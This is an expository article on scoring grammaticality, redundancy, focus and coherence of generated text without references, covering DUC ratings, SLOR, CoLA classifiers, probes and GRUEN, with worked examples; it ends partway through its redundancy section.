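# Scoring the linguistic quality of generated text without reference texts: grammaticality, redundancy, focus and coherence

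## What linguistic quality is and how it can be scored without a reference

Linguistic quality is how well a text is written, regardless of whether its content is true, complete or relevant to a request. Developers of summarisers, chatbots and other systems that generate text want to measure it often, but human raters are slow, so researchers have built programs, called automatic metrics, that score texts. Many metrics compare the generated text with a reference text, which is an example of good output written by a person. Reference-free metrics compute the score from the generated text alone, or from that text and its source.

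Bad writing takes several forms. This invented summary of a local news story has four faults:

> The repairs then took six weeks, and the bridge reopened on Sunday. Engineers closed the bridge in March after they found cracks in two of its supports. Two supports of the bridge had cracks, so drivers has to take the ferry. The town's bakery won a prize for its rye bread.

"Drivers has to" is ungrammatical. The third sentence repeats the cracks from the second. The bakery has nothing to do with the bridge. The order is wrong, since "then" in the first sentence refers to a closure the reader has not heard of yet. Every fact in the summary could still be true. A reader can spot these faults without the original story, which is the basic reason to think a program could find such faults without a reference.

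### The five DUC questions

The usual names for these faults come from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations of automatic summaries that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran. Dang (2005), in *Overview of DUC 2005*, lists five questions that human assessors answered about each summary, and NIST used the same five again in 2006. In close paraphrase:

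- Grammaticality: the summary should have no datelines, leftover system formatting, capitalisation errors or plainly ungrammatical sentences, such as fragments, that make it hard to read.
- Non-redundancy: the summary should not repeat itself needlessly, whether in whole sentences, in facts, or by using a name like "Bill Clinton" again where "he" would do.
- Referential clarity: a reader should easily see who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to, and what part each person or entity plays in the story.
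- Focus: sentences should contain only information that relates to the rest of the summary.
- Structure and coherence: the summary should have a clear organisation, with sentences that build on one another into a coherent account of a topic.

The assessors didn't need a reference summary or the topic to answer these questions. The last two are easy to confuse, but a set of sentences about one subject can pass on focus and still fail on structure and coherence.

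Later metrics usually drop referential clarity, which the bridge summary would also have lacked if it had begun "It reopened on Sunday". Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, built a metric for the other four qualities and left this one for future work, calling it challenging and most important in longer texts. Newer schemes for human raters often separate even fewer qualities. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) define fluency as grammatical English, include focus under coherence, and have no question about reference. "Fluency" is now the common label for sentence-level quality, and some datasets also use it to cover word choice or repetition.

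### How DUC 2006 collected its ratings

*Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) describes the procedure. NIST staff wrote 50 topics, each a request for information with 25 news articles that could answer it. Thirty-four research groups submitted systems, and NIST added a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Each of the 35 systems wrote a summary of at most 250 words for every topic, and the ten assessors wrote four more per topic.

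One assessor judged all the summaries for a topic, on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". The assessor answered the five linguistic questions first, then rated content, meaning how much of the information helped to answer the request. After finishing all their topics, the assessors gave each summary an overall score as a gut reaction, without direct access to their earlier scores. Many found it helpful to ask how much they would pay for the summary. According to the slides of Dang's workshop talk, judging took about five hours per topic, or about 250 hours in total, so a developer cannot repeat the exercise after every change to a system. Because each summary had a single judge, the ratings cannot be used to measure how closely two readers would have agreed.

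The baseline's results show that well-written text can still score poorly for content. It had the best average of all 35 systems for referential clarity (4.70), focus (4.56) and structure and coherence (4.22), but came second from last for content. The runner-up on structure and coherence averaged only 3.28. The baseline's high scores are unsurprising, since a journalist had written its sentences to appear in that order.

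Dang then asked how much each quality contributed to the overall score, using linear regression. The method finds one weight for each of the five qualities and one for content, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the overall scores. Across all ten assessors the fit had an R² of 0.59, meaning that the six ratings together accounted for 59% of the variation in overall scores. Content weighed most, and structure and coherence also mattered. The weights differed a good deal from one assessor to the next, as five of the ten show:

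| Assessor | Grammaticality | Non-redundancy | Referential clarity | Focus | Structure and coherence | Content | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| F | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| G | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

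Content had the largest weight for every assessor except G, who gave far more weight to structure. Among the five linguistic qualities, structure and coherence had the largest weight for eight of the ten assessors, while E gave the most weight to referential clarity and F to non-redundancy. Dang concluded that focus and non-redundancy had less impact. The evidence for this is weak in the case of focus, because its ratings were correlated with those for structure and referential clarity, and regression cannot cleanly separate the effects of correlated qualities. Good writing could raise the overall score of a summary with thin content. One text on global warming got 3 for content and 5 overall, even though it broke off in mid-sentence.

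### Why overlap with a reference is an indirect measure

The best-known automatic metrics are BLEU, which IBM researchers designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries. Both count the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that a generated text shares with one or more references. ROUGE-N is the share of the references' n-grams that also occur in the summary. BLEU works from the other side: pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and a repeated n-gram earns no more credit than the number of times it occurs in any single reference. The standard version combines sequences of one to four words:

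BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. It equals e^(1 − r/c) when the translation's length c is below the reference length r, and 1 otherwise.

These formulas account for the quality of the writing only through the reference. If a competent writer produced the reference, a long sequence that the output shares with it is probably grammatical. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, found that single-word matches best predicted whether a translation conveyed the meaning, while longer matches tracked its fluency better. They added that one number cannot be expected to track both meaning and fluency unless the two are highly correlated.

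A well-written text gets a low score if it uses different words or picks different facts from the reference. The DUC 2006 baseline came 34th out of 35 on ROUGE-2, the version that counts word pairs. That rank is fair to its content but useless for judging its prose. A badly written text can also get a high score. Moving the first sentence of the bridge summary to its proper place would repair the order but hardly change ROUGE-2, because only the few word pairs that straddle a sentence boundary would change.

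Conroy and Dang (2008), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar mismatch between ROUGE scores and human ratings in the DUC 2007 results. Seventeen systems ended their summaries with a sentence fragment and 15 with a complete sentence. The fragment group averaged 3.24 for grammaticality, against 3.88 for the other group, and 2.46 for content, against 2.79. Both differences were statistically significant. The groups' ROUGE-2 scores were 0.092 and 0.098, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These were different systems, so the fragments may not explain the whole difference in ratings, but ROUGE clearly failed to measure something that the assessors noticed.

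Pitler, Louis and Nenkova (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization*, partly blame ROUGE for the neglect of writing quality, because it let developers check content as often as they liked, and so they improved content. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU and ROUGE were still among the main indicators. In a sample of 50 papers, only 21 to 36% of the metrics mentioned came with a statement of which quality they measure.

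### What a reference-free metric takes as input

Some reference-free metrics take only the generated text, the simplest example being a count of repeated phrases. Others also take the source, such as the document behind a summary or the conversation before a reply. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys both kinds. Comparing the output with the source is mostly a way to check content. For example, a program might answer the same questions from the summary and from the document, then compare the answers. Ito and colleagues note that this approach is hard to apply to duplicated information, incoherence or poor fluency. Most methods for assessing those problems use only the output.

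A metric with either kind of input can be trained on human ratings. Its developers fit a model to a collection of rated texts, such as the DUC summaries, so that it predicts the rating a person would give. SUM-QE, for instance, takes only the summary as input and was trained on DUC scores. Such a metric needs no references, but it needs ratings, which also cost money. Zhu and Bhat warn that it may do poorly on kinds of text missing from its training data.

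### The basic tools

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, though in practice researchers add up the logarithms. Since every further word lowers the total, they often use perplexity, which averages over the n words of the text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. Metrics use low perplexity as a sign of good writing. Pitler and colleagues give two reasons: people read frequent words and phrases faster, and the probabilities of short word sequences also reflect some aspects of grammar.

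Masked language models such as BERT predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In "drivers [blank] to take the ferry", such a model should give "have" or "had" a much higher probability than "has". BERT does not directly compute the probability of a sentence, so Zhu and Bhat approximate it by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

Sentence embeddings turn a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between vectors u and v:

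cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pitler and colleagues used an older version with word counts as the vectors' entries, and noticed a problem that also applies to embeddings. Some similarity between neighbouring sentences makes a text coherent, but a lot of it means the text is repetitive, so the same value can count in favour of a text's coherence and against it on redundancy.

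An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate text. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes judges that score one text against a written rubric or choose the better of two, with or without a reference. Judges can also give reasons for their scores, which *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) counts as an advantage over older metrics. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. But small changes to the prompt can alter the ratings. In the papers that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, the median correlation between judges and humans was around 0.4 or lower for both fluency and coherence.

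### Correlation, over single texts and over systems

The standard test of a metric is how well its scores correlate with human ratings of the same texts. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on how the metric and the humans order the texts. Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way, minus the share they order differently. All three run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. They can give somewhat different values for the same data. For example, Dang reports a Spearman correlation of 0.72 and a Pearson correlation of 0.83 between the average content scores and average overall scores of the DUC 2006 systems.

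Zhu and Bhat measured correlation at the instance level, where each data point is one text. On 2,086 news summaries from four neural systems, the best versions of BLEU and ROUGE both had a Spearman correlation of only 0.11 with human ratings of grammar, and 0.17 and 0.20 respectively with ratings of non-redundancy. Their correlations with grammar ratings were much higher on a set of simplified sentences, at 0.55 and 0.61. Each output in that set had eight references, which probably covered more of the acceptable ways to write the sentence, but few projects can afford that many.

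At the system level, each data point is the average over all the texts of one system. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single ratings and scores, so the correlations are usually higher. For 51 summarisers in a 2011 evaluation, Zhu and Bhat report a Spearman correlation between ROUGE and readability ratings of 0.25 over single summaries and 0.52 over systems. Trained metrics show a similar gap. The best models of Pitler and colleagues picked the better of two systems 90% of the time, but the better of two summaries of the same articles only 70% of the time, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A metric can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but unreliable for judging whether a particular text is well written.

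## Grammaticality: whether the sentences are well formed

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language. Nobody has written those rules down completely enough for a program to check every sentence against them, so metrics score a related property that can differ from grammaticality, usually how probable the sentence is or how acceptable a speaker would find it.

### Hard cases

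The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he made it up in the 1950s. Yet people find it grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* An ungrammatical sentence can also be relatively probable. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, discuss "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should agree with "key", but speakers often make it agree with a plural noun that comes just before it, so the mistake appears regularly in language models' training text.

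Acceptability is broader than grammaticality. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) lists meaning, context and even sentence length among the factors that affect it, so a rater may well give Chomsky's sentence a low mark. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, point out that an ungrammatical sentence can be acceptable in a poem or an informal conversation. They define fluency as how natural a sentence seems to a reader, and note that other researchers use "grammaticality", "naturalness" or "readability" for nearly the same thing.

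Whether a sentence counts as well formed can depend on what the system was supposed to write. "Bridge closed for repairs" is a normal headline, but in the body of a summary it is a fragment, which is a fault under the DUC question on grammaticality. Dialect matters too. "He don't live here" is grammatical in many varieties of English but not in the standard one. A metric based on edited news will probably mark it down, which is appropriate in a news summary but not in a novel character's speech. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) warns that people's judgments also depend partly on how much non-standard usage they have encountered.

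### From sentence probability to SLOR

The simplest score is ln p_M(S), the log-probability of the sentence S under a language model M. It punishes long sentences, and a rare word also lowers it a lot, even where the word fits perfectly. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for both:

SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

Here |S| is the number of words and p_u(S) is the product of their unigram probabilities, meaning how often each word occurs in a large corpus regardless of context. Kann and colleagues explain the idea with two equally fluent sentences, one about a citizen of France and one about a citizen of Tuvalu. The table adds two broken sentences, and all its numbers are invented:

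| Sentence | Words | ln p_M | ln p_u | ln p_M per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a citizen of France | 6 | −16 | −36 | −2.67 | 3.33 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu | 6 | −22 | −42 | −3.67 | 3.33 |
| He is citizen a of France | 6 | −33 | −36 | −5.50 | 0.50 |
| He are citizen | 3 | −19 | −20 | −6.33 | 0.33 |

"He are citizen" scores higher than the sentence about Tuvalu on plain log-probability only because it is shorter. Dividing by length fixes that but still leaves the Tuvalu sentence one point below the France sentence. The model gives "France" a log-probability of −3 in context and "Tuvalu" −9, while their unigram log-probabilities are −9 and −15. Subtracting the unigram values removes the difference, leaving 6 for both words. With a real model, the gap in context would rarely match the unigram gap so exactly.

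Hu and colleagues show that SLOR can also be read as an average of how strongly each word is associated with the words before it. In the example, "He is a citizen of" makes either country's name about 400 times as likely as it is on its own (e⁶ ≈ 403). In the scrambled sentence, the preceding words are much less help in predicting the next one.

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 shortened texts of one or two sentences, produced by four systems. Three to five people rated each text for fluency. SLOR's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for log-probability per word and 0.325 for perplexity. The best overlap metric reached 0.429 but needed several references. Perplexity's low figure is a little misleading, because perplexity ranks sentences exactly as log-probability per word does but stretches the bad end of the scale, which can lower Pearson's r. Within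 the output of any single system, SLOR's correlation was only 0.26 to 0.36, since those texts differed less in quality.

SLOR also assumes that every model needs the same correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula called MORCELA, which has two adjustable weights:

score = (ln p_M(S) − β ln p_u(S) + γ) / |S|

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. Fitting the weights to human ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal gave β below 1 and γ above 0 for every model tried, so SLOR over-corrects for both word frequency and length. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context. The fitted weights raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17, which closed almost half the gap to 0.86, the correlation between two halves of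 the human raters. However, the metric now needs human ratings, and weights that suit linguists' examples may not suit generated summaries.

### Why no correction turns probability into grammaticality

Hu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on its message m, meaning what the writer wants to express, and on whether the writer makes an error in expressing it. If errors are rare, with probability ε, then approximately:

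ln P(grammatical sentence) ≈ ln P(m)

ln P(sentence with one error) ≈ ln P(m) + ln ε + constant

An error thus lowers a sentence's log-probability by a roughly fixed amount, but the messages that sentences convey vary enormously in probability. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

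The theory predicts that probability should work well on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that mean the same and differ by one error, and badly on a mixed set of sentences. The researchers confirmed this with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. On the mixed set, none of the five scores tested, including SLOR, had an AUC above 0.75. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5.

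Each sentence in a summary or a chatbot's reply has its own message, so a low SLOR for one sentence is weak evidence that it contains an error. Probability is more reliable for choosing between two wordings of the same sentence.

### Masked words and worst words

The masked-word score from BERT uses the context on both sides of each word:

l(S) = Σ log p(wⱼ | all the other words of S)

In "drivers has to take the ferry", "drivers" and "has" are each unlikely next to the other, so one agreement error usually lowers the score twice. Without further correction, the total is still lower for long sentences and sentences with rare words.

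*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that the best model in a 2017 study, a recurrent neural network, had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 with human acceptability ratings. In later experiments, BERT and XLNet, which both use the context on either side of a word, reached 0.70 to 0.74. Some of the improvement may come from differences between the experiments. The overview also reports that ratings bunch closer together when people see a sentence in context than when they see it alone. This complicates scoring whole texts, since most acceptability data consist of isolated sentences.

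Averaging is also a problem because a few mistakes can spoil a summary but barely change its average log-probability. In *SUM-QE*, Xenouleas, Malakasiotis and colleagues therefore tried computing perplexity over only the k least likely tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a 250-token summary has an average log-probability of −3, and two mistakes lower two tokens from −3 to −12. Perplexity over the whole text rises by about 7%. With k = 5, perplexity more than triples if the five least likely tokens averaged −9 before the mistakes.

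Choosing k is difficult. Xenouleas and colleagues found that the best value varied so much between the 2005, 2006 and 2007 DUC data that they considered the method impractical. Without human ratings, a developer cannot find the right k for a new kind of text. The worst tokens may also be unusual names rather than mistakes.

### Classifiers trained on linguists' examples

A different approach is to train a model on sentences that people have already judged. The usual training set for English is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced. It contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, and about 70% of them are acceptable. Most of the labels are the judgments that the linguists printed next to their examples. For example, "The book was written by John" is labeled acceptable, and "Books were sent to each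 other by the students" is labeled unacceptable.

A developer can build a classifier by further training a model such as BERT on these labels until it gives high scores to acceptable sentences and low scores to the rest. The classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups. Word frequency alone would not separate them well, because linguists often write grammatical examples that are odd, and their bad examples often use common words.

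However, linguists choose examples to test theories of grammar, and these may not contain the errors that machines make. CoLA also excludes words outside the 100,000 most frequent in a British corpus, and its fragments were expanded into full sentences. For example, the ungrammatical phrase "The Bill's book" became "The Bill's book has a red cover". A classifier trained on CoLA therefore sees few sentences that break off halfway, and probably no stray datelines or leftover formatting, all of which the DUC question covers.

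It is unclear how much this matters, because Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence. They trained simple classifiers on BLiMP, a set of minimal pairs that covers agreement and other points of grammar, and tested them on ordinary sentences in which a program had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The AUC was 0.97 or 0.98, so training on subtle errors also taught the classifiers to detect crude ones. But the classifiers used the internal states of newer language models, and randomly corrupted sentences are easier to spot than most machine errors.

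One remedy is to build the data from realistic errors. *DaLA* (2025) does this for Danish, with 14 functions that each introduce a common real-world error into a correct sentence. The same method could imitate the typical errors of a particular text generator, if its developers know what those are.

### Grammar checkers

Counting the errors that a grammar checker finds would show the developer what was wrong, but the evidence for this method is thin and mostly discouraging. In *Treat the system like a human student*, Tian, Douratsos and Groves (2018) collected judgments from at least five people on each of 4,000 machine-translated sentences. They trained classifiers on dozens of features to predict whether most people would call a sentence "perfectly good". One feature was whether LanguageTool, an open-source rule-based checker, found any grammatical error.

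The best classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for always answering "not perfect". LanguageTool contributed very little. Its rules mostly look at neighbouring words, so it flagged "a number of sugar beet growers" because it treated "sugar", not "growers", as the noun that "a number of" belongs to. The LanguageTool feature was only yes-or-no, so a count from a better tool might still help.

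The most useful feature was the probability that a parser (a program that works out sentence structure) assigned to its best analysis of a sentence. Perplexity on its own did no better than labelling every sentence "not perfect". Even the best classifier missed obvious errors such as "The Nobel laureate Gary Becker disagree with this view", and it rejected "The Value of European Values", a title-like fragment that the human judges found natural.

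Error counts look more useful for text written by language learners. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) predicted ratings of sentences from learners' essays and included the number of misspellings among its measures. SLOR did not predict those ratings well. Unlike learners, current language models rarely misspell words, so a spelling count would probably be zero for nearly everything they write.

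### GRUEN's grammaticality score

The GRUEN metric of Zhu and Bhat combines the masked-word method with a CoLA classifier. It splits the text into n sentences and computes two numbers for each sentence i. One is lᵢ, the masked-word sum that BERT provides. The other is gᵢ, the output of a BERT model trained on CoLA. The printed formula averages their sum:

y_g = Σ (lᵢ + gᵢ) / n

This formula leaves out a step. A ten-word sentence might have an lᵢ of −25, while the classifier's output, gᵢ, normally lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two directly would always give a strongly negative result. Yet Zhu and Bhat report scores like 0.2 and 0.7 for individual texts, so lᵢ must be rescaled somehow. Anyone who wants to reproduce the metric will need to take the rescaling from the published code.

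In Zhu and Bhat's example, "Orellana shown red card for throwing grass at Sergio Busquets" gets 0.2, and the same sentence with "was shown a red card" gets 0.7. They attribute the low score to what the model learned from CoLA. The first version reads like a newspaper headline, so the low score is right if the system was writing a summary but would be wrong if it was writing headlines.

Taking the average also means that one bad sentence lowers GRUEN's score only slightly. If nine sentences score 0.7 and one scores 0.2, the text gets 0.65, although a reader would notice the bad sentence.

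When Zhu and Bhat tested parts of GRUEN separately on news summaries, this module accounted for most of the full metric's 0.43 correlation with grammar ratings. They did not test the masked-word score lᵢ and the CoLA classifier's score gᵢ separately, so it is hard to say whether the classifier adds much.

### Looking inside the language model

Two papers from 2026 suggest that language models hold more information about grammaticality than can be read from their probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They ran both versions through six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers the model has computed) at the last token. Then they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell good sentences from damaged ones using only those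 numbers.

The probes were not trained on CoLA, but they reached an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.82 on it, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for log-probability per token from the same models. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one described something implausible, the probes were worse than probability at picking the plausible one. This is a good sign, because a grammar score should not depend on whether the content is plausible. Probes trained on English also beat probability in most comparisons in six other languages, though not on Dutch minimal pairs.

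Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new sentence counts as grammatical if its hidden state, after centring, points towards the grammatical side. They found a clear separation that plausibility and other related properties could not fully explain, and that carried over to kinds of error the probe had not been fitted on.

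Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is easier than probing it, and works without access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues argue that this underestimates models' grammatical ability, since a correct answer also requires understanding the question. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the probes beat prompting with a few examples on every dataset. The models tested were fairly small and not trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the best current chatbots. It is also unclear how well probe scores agree with human ratings of generated text, as opposed to linguists' examples.

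### When nearly every sentence is grammatical

Hu and colleagues observe that language models now virtually always produce grammatical sentences under normal settings, so grammaticality is a poor way to compare strong systems. Human fluency ratings show the same ceiling effect. The problem had already appeared with older systems. In three sets of dialogue responses that Zhu and Bhat used, people rated 64% of the outputs as good for naturalness and 7% as bad, and most metrics had near-zero correlations with these ratings.

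A metric's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a metric flags 80% of ungrammatical sentences and wrongly flags 20% of grammatical ones, which is probably better than the probes do on CoLA. In a collection like CoLA, where about 30% of sentences are ungrammatical, 63% of the flagged sentences would be ungrammatical. If a system makes an error in only 1% of its sentences, that share falls to 4%.

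Comparing systems is also hard, because the metric would flag 20.6% of the sentences from a system with a 1% error rate and 21.2% from one with a 2% error rate. A slight difference in vocabulary or sentence length could easily hide or reverse that gap.

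## Redundancy: unnecessary repetition within a text

Language models that almost never write an ungrammatical sentence can still repeat themselves. Repetition isn't always a fault, so the DUC question covers only needless repetition. A summary about a bridge has to use the word "bridge" several times to stay on its subject. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes returning to earlier elements in this way as part of how long texts hold together.

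One test for redundancy is to delete the repeated part and see whether the reader loses anything. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) similarly defines redundancy as information that a writer can remove without affecting the intended meaning. In the bridge summary, "Two supports of the bridge had cracks" can go because it repeats information from the previous sentence. The test is too strict for some texts, such as long reports, where a closing summary adds no facts but many readers want one.

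A text can repeat a string of words exactly or restate a fact in new words. Repetition can also occur within one sentence, as in Zhu and Bhat's example, "In 2012, Spain won the European Championships for a second time in 2012."

A system that writes nearly the same text every time lacks diversity, but each text may still be free of redundancy. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found both problems in generated records for 167,034 patients. The software had copied a patient's full source text into every item extracted from it, and the model had also written identical text for different patients. Storing each source text once would fix the copying without losing information, but removing the identical text across patients would also discard genuine repeats, since two patients can have the same symptom.

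### Counting repeated phrases

The simplest measures compare the number of distinct n-grams with the total number:

distinct-n = distinct n-grams / all n-grams

repetition rate = 1 − distinct-n

The looping text "the bridge is closed and the bridge is closed and the bridge is closed" has 14 words, which form 13 word pairs. Only five of these pairs are distinct: "the bridge", "bridge is", "is closed", "closed and" and "and the". Distinct-2 is therefore 5/13, or 0.38, and the repetition rate is 8/13, or 0.62.

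The two formulas carry the same information about a single text, but researchers developed them for different problems. The repetition rate became common around 2020 as a way to detect looping output. Dialogue researchers introduced distinct-n in 2016 to measure diversity, because chatbots kept giving the same bland replies. They pool all the replies before counting. If a chatbot answers 100 questions with "I'm not sure about that", each reply has a distinct-2 of 1, since none of its four word pairs recurs. The pooled replies have only four distinct pairs out of 400, so distinct-2 falls to 0.01. If a paper doesn't explain what it pooled, its distinct-n scores could reflect repetition within each text or across texts.

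The compression ratio comes from ordinary file compression:

compression ratio = compressed size / original size

The compression program gzip replaces a string that occurred earlier with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so a repetitive text shrinks more and has a lower ratio of compressed to original size. Some papers invert this ratio, so that a higher value means more repetition. Gzip also gives common letters shorter codes, so even a text without repeated phrases shrinks somewhat. Researchers have used gzip both to detect loops and to measure the diversity of a set of outputs. If the set is large, the result can depend on the order of the outputs, because gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes.

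None of these measures distinguishes necessary repetition from unnecessary repetition. The second and third sentences of the bridge summary contain 27 word pairs in total, and only "the bridge" occurs twice. The repetition rate of about 4% therefore comes entirely from a useful repetition, and the needless repetition about the cracks does not raise it.

It is also hard to say what rate of repetition is too high. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) measured the share of 4-grams that had already occurred in the same text, for 100 generated texts in each of three fields. The average was 12.1% for legal texts, 21.2% for medical texts and 29.6% for general texts. Longer texts also tend to have higher rates, because phrases like "of the" recur. A developer should therefore compare a text's rate with those of good texts of the same kind and length.

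Some researchers use entropy, which is low when a few words make up much of the text. *Beyond Frequency* gives a formula for redundancy that, with a sign error corrected, reads:

redundancy = 1 − H / log₂|V|, where H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability of word v. If p(v) is the word's share of the text, the formula overstates the redundancy of short texts. A text of 100 different words has an H of log₂ 100, or 6.64. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, its redundancy is 0.57, although it repeats no words. The formula also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a repeated phrase from the same words scattered through the text.

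### Loops in reasoning models

Some models that write out long reasoning before they answer still get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counts a response as looping if any 30-gram occurs in it at least 20 times. When it always chose the most probable next token, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, had a looping rate of 0.76, which apparently means that 76% of its responses looped. The larger Phi-4-reasoning had a rate of 0.43.

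A looser definition, which required only a 10-gram that occurs ten times, gave many false alarms. Nearly all the additional responses that the researchers checked were harmless. For example, a mathematical solution may have to repeat the same long expression many times. Small changes to the strict definition had little effect. The small model's rate stayed between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers varied the phrase length from 20 to 40 tokens and the minimum count from 20 to 60.

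Exact phrase counts work less well when a model repeats a thought in slightly different words. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) separates loops of digits, which occurred in all types of model tested, from loops of statements, which occurred mostly in reasoning models. Neither model size nor training on a larger model's outputs correlated significantly with looping. *ENTRA* (2026) uses entropy to measure a milder fault, in which models keep re-checking conclusions they have already reached. A second check may be worthwhile if the first was unreliable, though, so low entropy doesn't prove that the check was unnecessary.

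### GRUEN's comparison of sentence pairs

The redundancy module of GRUEN compares every sentence in a text with every other sentence. It computes four features for each pair:

- Longest common substring: the longest string of characters that occurs in both sentences, as a share of the shorter sentence's length in characters.
- Longest run of common words: the same idea in whole words, as a share of the shorter sentence's word count.
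- Edit distance: how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, as a share of the longer sentence's length.
- Number of common words: how many words the sentences share in any order, as a share of the shorter sentence's word count.

The score is

y_r = −0.1 × Σ mᵢⱼ

where mᵢⱼ is the number of features, from 0 to 4, that cross their thresholds for sentences i and j. A text without such pairs scores 0.

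Zhu and Bhat list the thresholds as <80%, <80%, >60% and <80%. These must be the conditions for avoiding a penalty, because otherwise sentences would be penalised for being different. A pair of sentences is therefore penalised when an overlap feature is above 80% or the edit distance is below 60%.

Four examples in the paper confirm this reading. Each starts with "The monkey took a bunch of bananas on the desk." The table gives the features for each second sentence, counting spaces and full stops as characters, with the values that lead to a penalty in bold:

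| Second sentence | Common substring | Run of common words | Edit distance | Common words | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took a bunch of bananas on the desk. | **95%** | **89%** | **21%** | **89%** | −0.4 |
| The first sentence again, plus a long clause about guests | **98%** | **100%** | 61% | **100%** | −0.3 |
| The monkey took a large bunch of bananas on the red desk. | 53% | 50% | **18%** | **100%** | −0.2 |
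| It took bunches of banana on the desks. | 31% | 25% | **34%** | 50% | −0.1 |

The bold values match the features that Zhu and Bhat list for each example. In the second row, the extra clause raises the edit distance to just over 60%, but the other three features still detect the copied sentence. In the third, the words "large" and "red" break up the common strings, so only the edit distance and the word count detect the repetition. In the last, the changed word endings prevent exact word matches, so only the edit distance detects it.

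If the second sentence were "The animal stole the fruit," it would add almost nothing, but the only words it would share with the first are its two uses of "the", or 40% of its words. The longest common substring is 19% of its length and the edit distance is above 60%, so the pair gets no penalty. Zhu and Bhat acknowledge that the module misses paraphrases, as well as repetition inside a sentence, because it only compares different sentences. The repetition rate would at least count the second "in 2012" in the sentence about Spain.

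The module can also penalize sentences that state different facts. "The north bridge reopened on Sunday after six weeks of repairs" and "The south bridge reopened on Sunday after six weeks of repairs" would get the full penalty of 0.4. An editor might combine them, but deleting either one would lose information.

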